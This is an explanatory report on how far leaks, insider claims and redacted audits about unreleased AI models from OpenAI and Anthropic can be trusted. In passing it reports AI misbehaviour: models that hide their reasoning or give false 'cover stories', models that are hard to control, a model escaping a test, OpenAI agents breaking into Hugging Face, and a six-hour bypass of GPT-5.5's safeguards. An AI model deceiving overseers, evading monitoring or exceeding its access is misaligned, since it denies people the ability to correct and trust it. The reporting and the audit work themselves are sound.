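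OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. The day before, Altman had posted a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) identified the model as Garlic, citing The Information, and *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* (Harvey, 2025) did the same without giving a source. But OpenAI told reporters that customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, which is hard to reconcile with Garlic still needing post-training nine days before the release. GPT-5.2 fits Altman's description of the reasoning model due "next week" at least as well as it fits the description of Garlic.

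Readers have therefore disagreed about which code name refers to which release. AI Scroll's *GPT 5.3 "Garlic" Update Rumor Roundup*, a weak source that collects rumours, is useful mainly as evidence of this disagreement.

| Proposed match | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Garlic was GPT-5.2 | Altman's video | Garlic apparently still needed post-training when customers were already testing GPT-5.2 |
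| Shallotpeat was GPT-5.2, and Garlic was GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 | The dates fit, and Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's losses as improving from GPT-5.3 | Altman's video, and the matching prices and cutoffs of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex |
| GPT-5.2 was an early Garlic, GPT-5.3 the finished one, and Shallotpeat was GPT-5.5 (AI Scroll) | Chen spoke of releasing "a version" of Garlic | Garlic already used fixes from Shallotpeat's development |

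Part of the disagreement may come from assuming that each code name belongs to one product. If Garlic was the name of a base model, OpenAI could have released an early version as GPT-5.2 and better-trained versions as GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, describes GPT-5.3-Codex as combining the strengths of GPT-5.2 and its coding version, which would fit a shared base. But the loss figures seem to separate GPT-5.2 from the later models, which is evidence against a shared base. OpenAI's head of training research, Aidan Clark, told reporters that GPT-5.2 had improvements in pretraining, but refused to discuss the methods.

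So Garlic almost certainly existed, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it arrived in nine days or two months. If Garlic was GPT-5.2, the claim about its ability is easier to check. On GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, it also beat Gemini 3 Pro.

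The bigger model that Chen mentioned may have been Spud. In March 2026, The Information reported another Altman memo, which said OpenAI had finished pretraining Spud and expected to have a "very strong model" in "a few weeks". Altman thought it could "really accelerate the economy", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about a month later, on April 23, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identified it as Spud.

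The memo was right about the model and its timing. Its description "very strong" was also true, since GPT-5.5 took first place on Artificial Analysis's index by three points, as Handy AI reported. But a reader of the memo couldn't have predicted the size of that lead. More specific rumours from anonymous sources were less accurate. According to one, the model would launch on April 14 with a context length of 2 million tokens. GPT-5.5 came out nine days later with about half that.

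### The draft announcement of Claude Mythos

The clearest case is a leaked draft of an Anthropic blog post about a new model. On March 26, 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including the draft, where anyone could find them. Its publishing software made uploads public by default, and someone had failed to change the setting. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reports that two outside security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, separately found and reviewed the material.

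The draft described Claude Mythos as "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". It announced a class of models larger and more capable than Opus, with dramatically higher scores than Claude Opus 4.6 in programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. According to the draft, the model was far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities, and selected organisations would get it first to give defenders a head start. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was testing the model with early customers and considered it "a step change".

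Twelve days later, on April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview for selected organisations only, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported. The draft was right about the model's existence and the first stage of its release, and broadly right about its abilities, since Mythos Preview was months ahead of trend in cybersecurity. The page data included a publication date, but Fortune didn't report it, so there is no predicted date to check.

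The leak was less reliable about the model's name. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the draft, one using the name Mythos and the other Capybara, although the second still had "Mythos" in its subtitle by mistake. Anthropic was apparently still choosing, so someone who saw only the second version's main text could have predicted the wrong name from a genuine company document.

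The drafts also said that access for software developers would gradually expand and that Anthropic wanted to make the model cheaper to run before any general release. At the announcement, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to make that version generally available. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic always expected to release a later version to the public instead, but most readers of the drafts would have expected wider access to the version described in them.

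The draft was still much less informative than a test result, because the passages that Fortune and The Decoder reported contained no benchmark scores. A forecaster could raise their estimate for the next Claude, but could not work out whether it was two or ten months ahead of trend.

### Documents, named people and unnamed sources

A leaked document is useful because several people can examine the same words. With the Mythos draft, they could also ask the company whether it was real. Leaked documents can still be inaccurate, because companies change drafts and write announcements to promote their products.

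OpenAI's public code revealed GPT-5.4 in much the same way. eWeek's *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)* describes two proposed changes to OpenAI's coding tool that mentioned the model by name, one of them a command to turn on its "Fast mode". OpenAI removed both within hours, and an employee posted and then deleted a screenshot of the model in a menu. OpenAI did release a GPT-5.4, so the code was good evidence of the name and an upcoming release, but it contained almost nothing about what the model could do.

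Named statements are easier to hold someone to, but they haven't been clearly more accurate than anonymous ones. Altman's denial of the Orion story was misleading at best, while the unnamed sources who said Orion existed were right. Sutskever was right about pretraining at the time, but he also had a new company built on the idea that the field needed a different approach. Graham predicted on April 7 that other companies would take six to 18 months to release models like Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days later and matched an early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network, though not the version that Anthropic had launched.

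Unnamed sources have the most mixed record, partly because the label covers such different people. Bloomberg's sources on Orion seem to have known its test results, while Sacks was passing on gossip. The Spud report combined an unnamed source with the chief executive's written words, which may be why it did well on timing. A journalist knows how close a source was to the work, but usually can't tell readers much about it.

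### Are names and dates more reliable than abilities?

The main cases only partly support the idea that leaks are more accurate about a model's name and release date than about its abilities. The idea is plausible because hundreds of employees may know a code name and a planned launch week, while few have seen a full set of test results.

| Report | Existence | Timing | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
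| Business Insider on GPT-5, March 2024 | Unclear which model | Wrong by about a year | True but vague |
| Sacks on GPT-5, April 2024 | Unclear which model | Wrong by over a year | True but vague |
| The Verge on Orion, autumn 2024 | Right | About two months early | None checked |
| The Information and Bloomberg on Orion, November 2024 | Right | Right | Mostly right |
| The Information on GPT-5, summer 2025 | Right | Right | Probably too low |
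| The Information on Garlic, December 2025 | Almost certainly right | Unclear | Right if it was GPT-5.2 |
| The Information on Spud, March 2026 | Right | Right | True but vague |
| Mythos draft, March 2026 | Right | No date reported | Right, but no scores |

The reports were most accurate about whether a model existed, and none described one that clearly didn't. They got dates right three times and wrong three times, which is no better than their record on abilities. There are too few cases to establish whether claims about dates or abilities are more reliable. The cases also aren't independent, since The Information produced or helped produce half of them and may have used some of the same sources.

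The model's stage of development may matter more. The correct dates all came late in development, when Orion was in post-training, GPT-5 was close to launch, and Spud had finished pretraining. Business Insider's sources, by contrast, gave a date for a model still in training. A forecaster who sees a leaked date should therefore look for signs of how far along the model is.

Code names should also be counted separately from product names. The leaked code names Orion and Spud were correct, but they didn't reveal that the products would be called GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. Apple's leakers also struggle with names. AppleInsider's *Ming-Chi Kuo*, a profile of an analyst known for accurate reports on Apple's suppliers, explains that Kuo is strongest on device details because Apple often decides names and release dates too late to predict. Suppliers have to know the size of a phone's screen before they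 can make it, but they don't need to know how well a language model will write code, which can change until the last weeks of training.

### Why the record looks better than it is

People remember leaks that came true and forget most of the others. Suppose that a source is right a fraction *a* of the time, and that people remember a fraction *h* of the correct claims and *m* of the false ones. The source will then seem to have an accuracy of

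$$\frac{a h}{a h + (1-a)m}$$

If 30% of a source's claims are true, but people remember 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, the source will seem right 79% of the time.

Luck makes this worse when many people are guessing. Suppose 200 accounts each guess which of four weeks a model will come out in, for three models in a row. On average, about three accounts will get all three right by chance, and people will quote those accounts before the fourth release.

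An account can also make its record look good by deleting its mistakes. In 2023 an anonymous poster called Jimmy Apples spread the rumour that OpenAI had achieved AGI, or artificial general intelligence, internally. Jorterder (2023) argued in *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally* that earlier correct predictions made the poster a credible insider. A commenter replied that Jimmy Apples deleted old posts every few months, so the evidence came from other people's copies. The commenter also mentioned a claim that GPT-5 had finished training in October 2022. That can't be true of the GPT-5 that OpenAI released, because its training data includes events from 2024.

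A similar rumour spread in January 2025, and Altman told people to lower their expectations (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). OpenAI's next big release was GPT-4.5, a month later. People discussing how reliable leaks are now often mention the Mythos leak but rarely this rumour.

A leak from one account may seem to have four or five sources by the time most people see it. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) traces the usual route on X. An account called "leo" posts a leak, a larger account called "Chubby" repeats it to more than 130,000 followers, and investors and writers add their own theories. Axios calls leo reliable but doesn't say how many of the account's leaks were right or wrong.

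The eight cases in the table have the same selection bias. They concern famous models, most of which became famous because something was released. A false report about an obscure project, or a true one about a model that its developer cancelled, can rarely be checked.

### Attempts to keep score

The website AppleTrack tried to solve this problem for Apple rumours by giving each source an accuracy percentage, which it updated after product launches. In November 2020, it had the journalist Mark Gurman at 88.7% and Kuo at 78%. A version of the ranking from another date, which EugW copied to the MacRumors forum, gave The Information 90%. That is encouraging because The Information also published many of the AI reports, but the score covers its reporting on Apple, which was probably done by different reporters.

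Such percentages can still mislead. A source that predicts a new iPhone every September will score well easily, while one that reports surprising details will make more mistakes but may be more useful. Percentages based on few claims are also unreliable, since a source with nine correct claims out of ten could have a true accuracy of 60%. In the update after the November event, the bank Barclays's score rose from 57.9% to 64.7%, which suggests that it was based on very few claims. The trade newspaper DigiTimes's score changed by only 0.1 points.

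There doesn't seem to be an established scoreboard for AI leakers. All-In Predictions grades podcast forecasts, which include rumours only incidentally, and it gave Sacks a single verdict on both the date and the quality of the model. The annual *State of AI Report* keeps a better record of its own forecasts. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This record includes all its mistakes, although the resulting 48% accuracy looks poor beside the reputation of a popular leaker.

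## Why are insider claims hard to verify, and what would make them checkable?

Insider claims are hard to verify because insiders usually can't show their evidence, and because many make claims too vague for any later event to disprove. In *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic called the companies' unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones. They also said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely.

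### What outsiders can check in the Axios report

Some of the evidence in the story is public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians can check a published proof line by line without trusting the company that produced it.

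A correct proof of a famous conjecture is much better evidence of ability than an ordinary leak. But it doesn't show how much a mathematician contributed, how many attempts failed first or how much the computing cost. It is also weak evidence about other skills, so a forecaster could conclude that Anthropic had a model with exceptional mathematical ability but couldn't tell how well the next Claude would write software.

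The broader claims came without a model's name, a benchmark score or a date.

| Claim in the story | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| An unreleased Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis | The proof, but not the model's share of the work |
| Unreleased models are "far more powerful" than public ones | Nothing, without a named model and a score |
| The models are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests | Nothing, because the tests are private |
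| The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false "cover story" | Nothing, without the transcripts |
| Employees disagree about whether to release future models | Only what employees have said under their own names |

In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied having such models. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. There is little reason to doubt that stronger internal models exist, but a forecaster needs to know how much stronger they are.

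### Numbers can be vague too

Even a numerical claim can be unclear. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

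This doesn't mean Anthropic was improving its models 12 times as fast. Someone who does half of a job 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed finishes the job only 1.8 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. One straightforward interpretation is that AI helped Anthropic as much as if every technical employee, working without AI, did four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely. But Anthropic might have meant something weaker, such as faster coding, in which case the "4x" claim could be true.

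### Why five reports may be worth no more than one

When several people say the same thing, it sounds like strong confirmation. How strong it really is depends on where each of them got the information. Bayes' rule can be used to work this out:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

H is the claim and E is the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the odds that the claim is true before the evidence arrives. The second, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

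Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that Heron 4, the invented model with a new and much larger base, will be an unusually big improvement. Then a newspaper's source says that it will be. Such a source would say this 40% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds become 1 to 1, and the probability rises to 50%.

Independent reports from five newspapers would each multiply the odds by 4, or by 1,024 in total. The odds would then be 256 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. But if four of the newspapers had repeated the first one's story, there would be only one independent report, and the probability would still be 50%.

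Readers seldom know which of these cases they are in, and even slight doubt about whether the sources are independent can greatly lower the probability that the claim is true. If the forecaster gives a 1% chance that the five sources share an origin, that probability is 78% rather than 99%. If the forecaster gives a shared origin a 50% chance, it is only 51%. Five independent sources would all make a false claim only once in 100,000 times, but one shared source would make it once in ten, so five false reports almost certainly have the same origin.

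The same calculation shows why vague claims are weak evidence. Employees might call the next model "far more powerful" 90% of the time if it is an unusually big improvement and 60% of the time if it is an ordinary one. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the claim raises the forecaster's probability of an unusually big improvement from 20% to only 27%.

The Axios story draws on two dozen people, which is a lot of sources for a story of this kind. Their accounts are good evidence that employees are worried, because each of them can observe that directly. They are weaker evidence about the models, since people at one company may have seen the same internal chart or heard about the same alarming test from the same colleague. Agreement between employees of two rival companies counts for more, because the companies test different models. But Mills doesn't say which claims came from which company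 or how many people supported each one.

### Models that change or never come out

A precise claim can also become impossible to check. The released version may differ from the one the insider saw, as it did with o3, or the developer may never release the model. An employee may quote an exact score that is correct for a checkpoint nobody outside the company can run.

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic covers three unreleased models under the names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended between July and October. METR understood that Anthropic used other code names internally, so readers can't easily match these models with a leak or a later product.

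Even testers with early access can't always check the final version. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration and had to rely on OpenAI's word about the version customers received.

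### Confidentiality and the OpenAI dismissals

Insiders who give more detail may risk their jobs or a lot of money. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, gave up equity to be free to criticise the company. OpenAI also fired two researchers that year for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what the two had leaked.

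A more serious dispute began in October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement, in which the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said there had been a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

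The researchers give a different account, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR while METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said the reason given for the firing was "the way I communicated with METR", with no details and nothing in writing. Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni reported being told off for speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied leaking. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

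Outsiders can't decide between these accounts, because OpenAI won't describe what the researchers did, and the researchers say they weren't told either. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about information while doing useful safety work. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believed the researchers. He doesn't claim to know whether the dismissals were justified, and accepts that OpenAI could have legal reasons for keeping a good explanation private.

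Whoever is right, unclear limits on working with outside safety organisations give cautious employees a reason to say nothing or to speak only anonymously, so the public, including forecasters, gets fewer claims from people it can hold to account. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with such organisations.

### Motives to overstate and understate

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and investors like a company that is far ahead of its rivals. Employees who want to slow AI development may stress the most frightening results. Wang, one of the dismissed researchers, was among nearly 1,400 people who signed a petition asking the US government to control the pace of AI development. Wang guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of the staff at leading AI companies. Some of Axios's sources may have signed it too, but they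 could still be right, since they may have signed because of what they had seen.

Companies can also have reasons to make progress sound slower, for instance if a higher figure would require them to take precautions. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in that version and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

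"Roughly two" would have given readers a better idea of the evidence than Anthropic's "not yet" two, although the public wording was accurate and the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The difference mattered in practice. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

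### What insiders know that outsiders don't

Insiders have evidence nobody else has. They use the unreleased models every day and see the failed tests as well as the published ones. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says AI companies can also run their models with vastly more computing power than customers can. The companies may therefore see abilities in a public model that customers don't.

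METR's work at Anthropic supports this reply. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration before it saw the company's data, but then concluded that progress had roughly doubled in speed. Employees who had said it was speeding up were therefore right about the direction, but if "12 times as productive" was supposed to describe the company's progress, they were much less reliable about the amount.

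Insiders' claims therefore deserve different weights. An engineer who watched a model escape from a test is a good witness to the escape, but may be no better than an outsider at predicting whether researchers can solve the problem in a year. Mills's sources disagree on this question. Some think the control problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

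METR's study is the hardest case because a competent outside group saw the evidence but could publish only part of it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the study for eleven weeks, ending on October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power, staff numbers and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

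METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

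The public part relies heavily on Anthropic's capability index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. The index also covers only tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in messier work.

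Outsiders can rerun tests on the released Claude models, but that isn't enough to confirm the result. Mowshowitz points out that with only the released models, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to believe, but outsiders can't test them.

The missing evidence matters even more for predictions. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the following 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, and it had changed its mind about these obstacles several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the obstacles, so forecasters can't see the reasoning they would need to judge the prediction.

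According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a good reason if the details would help competitors, but a company with embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and readers couldn't tell the two cases apart.

There are still decent grounds for trusting METR. It accepts no payment from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models. It has also criticised Anthropic in public, finding in a May review (METR, 2026) that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. However, METR's team had some disagreements about the November findings, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted data. METR admits, according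 to Infobae, that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

It seems best to treat "about twice as fast" as a single well-informed report. KSL and ETV Bharat both carried the Associated Press story about it, and many other outlets wrote their own summaries, but all that coverage goes back to one assessment. Reading five of the articles therefore gives no more evidence than reading one.

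Redactions don't always do this much damage. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access so it could study the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. METR could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Evidence about supervision is presumably less useful to a competitor than evidence about how to train models faster.

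### Dated and sealed predictions

The easiest remedy is to make a claim specific enough to be proven wrong. An insider could give a 70% chance that Heron 4 will score at least 85% on a named benchmark in Epoch AI's first test of the released version, instead of saying that the model is far more powerful. The forecast's Brier score would then be 0.09 if the model reaches 85% and 0.49 if it doesn't. The forecast should also say that it is void if Heron 4 isn't released by a certain date, because a cancelled release wouldn't show that the prediction about ability was wrong. It is better to forecast the release separately.

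Insiders often can't publish such a prediction without breaking a promise of secrecy. A *cryptographic commitment* lets someone fix a prediction now and reveal it later. The insider writes a message m, adds a long random number r and calculates

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where the bars mean joining the two together and H is a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code of a good hash function to the text, or to find two texts with the same code. The insider publishes only c. After the model comes out, the insider publishes r and m, and anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the prediction hasn't changed. The random number is necessary because there are only so many likely predictions. Without it, a rival could calculate the code for "Heron 4 launches in March" and every similar sentence until one matched.

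A commitment proves that someone wrote the prediction before a certain date, but not that they had inside knowledge. Someone could also commit to twelve predictions, one for each month, and open only the correct one. To prevent this, a public register could list each person's commitments and count any left unopened by an agreed date as wrong. Revealing a prediction can still breach a confidentiality agreement, so the method suits people whose obligations will expire.

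Auditors could use commitments too. If METR published the code for its full 100-page report, anyone who received the report years later could confirm that it was the version METR had submitted to Anthropic. That wouldn't help readers now, but it would discourage both sides from misdescribing the contents.

### Prediction markets

Prediction markets let insiders reveal what they know without speaking. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 if Heron 4 comes out by the end of June, and nothing otherwise. At that price, traders put the chance at around 30%. An employee who knows the launch is on June 20 can buy contracts and make 70 cents on each. Buying pushes up the price, perhaps to 80 cents, and everyone else can see that the release has become more likely without knowing who bought or why.

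Robin Hanson, an economist who helped to develop these markets, wants insiders to trade because "the purpose of the market is to inform decisions" (Hong, 2026, *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*). The exchanges disagree with him. Kalshi, one of the largest, bans insider trading and searches employment records and social media for links between traders and events. *'Survival is at stake'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026.

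Some evidence suggests that informed people do trade. Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir, two law professors, studied bets with a win rate of nearly 70% and estimated that the traders had made $143 million. The profit is stronger evidence than the win rate, because someone who buys contracts at 70 cents should win about 70% of the time without special knowledge and make nothing overall.

In May 2026, US prosecutors charged an information security engineer at Google, a leading AI developer, with using inside information to make more than $1 million on Polymarket, another large exchange. The engineer didn't enter a plea at a first court appearance. The bets were about what people were searching for on Google, not the release of a model, but a finished model awaiting launch creates a similar opportunity because many employees have information that traders would pay for.

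Insider trading also harms the market, because ordinary traders lose money to insiders and will leave if they expect this. In a 2026 model by Singh Gill, a market is most accurate when the rules against insider trading are moderately enforced. This makes sense because with no enforcement there may be too few ordinary traders for insiders to trade with, while very strict enforcement keeps the insiders' knowledge out of the price. The model doesn't make such trades acceptable to an employer, and an employee who can delay a launch could profit by betting on a delay and causing it.

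For forecasting AI models, the bigger limitation is what the contracts cover. A contract on a release date is easy to settle, but one on whether Heron 4 is "the best model" has to be settled by a particular leaderboard, so the result also depends on that leaderboard's faults. Prices can also reflect rumours. If traders buy because of a post on X and a journalist then cites the higher price as confirmation, the post is still the only source.

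### Outside auditors and common measures

Auditors can check more than any market can, if the company lets them in. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but so far it has not. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement still falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

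Apollo's terms deal with some of the problems in the Anthropic case. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if it establishes the claims independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. This rule is useful because formal confirmation can turn an employee's private remark into a statement that the company has to stand behind. Even a refusal gives readers some information, though a company may have innocent reasons for it.

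These audits mostly address safety. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, which may reveal little about how well the next model will write code. A regular score on a common scale would help forecasters more. For example, a developer could let an outside evaluator run a fixed set of tests on its best internal model every three months and publish one number. That would replace "far more powerful" with a measurable difference, while revealing much less than a description of the training methods. METR's published estimate already uses scores from unreleased models, so such disclosure seems possible.

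But the companies would have to agree on the tests. Anthropic's index and OpenAI's loss figures both depend on private test material, so comparing them with a rival's results would require running the rival's model on the same tests. A developer might also start training its models for the chosen tests, so the evaluator would need to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly.

### Legal duties to disclose

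Everything above depends on the company's consent or an employee's willingness to take risks, but laws can make some disclosure compulsory. In 2025, a draft report for California's government warned of an "information asymmetry" between the public and people with privileged access to data. The report recommended transparency rules, whistleblower protection, outside evaluations and a system for reporting incidents, according to Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*. California passed a law, SB 53, later that year, and Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reported in December that New York was about to follow.

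SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report with each new frontier model. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also protects employees who work on serious safety risks when they report certain dangers to the authorities or within the company.

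That protection doesn't extend to anonymous interviews with journalists, so it wouldn't have covered Axios's sources for speaking to it. The summaries about internal models go to the state, not to the public. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would go further by giving both the government and the public a better view of how far companies have automated their AI research.

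SB 53 also has a gap that affects forecasters. It requires a published report with each new frontier model, but it defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, so the requirement would not apply to them, although Anthropic could still choose to publish reports.
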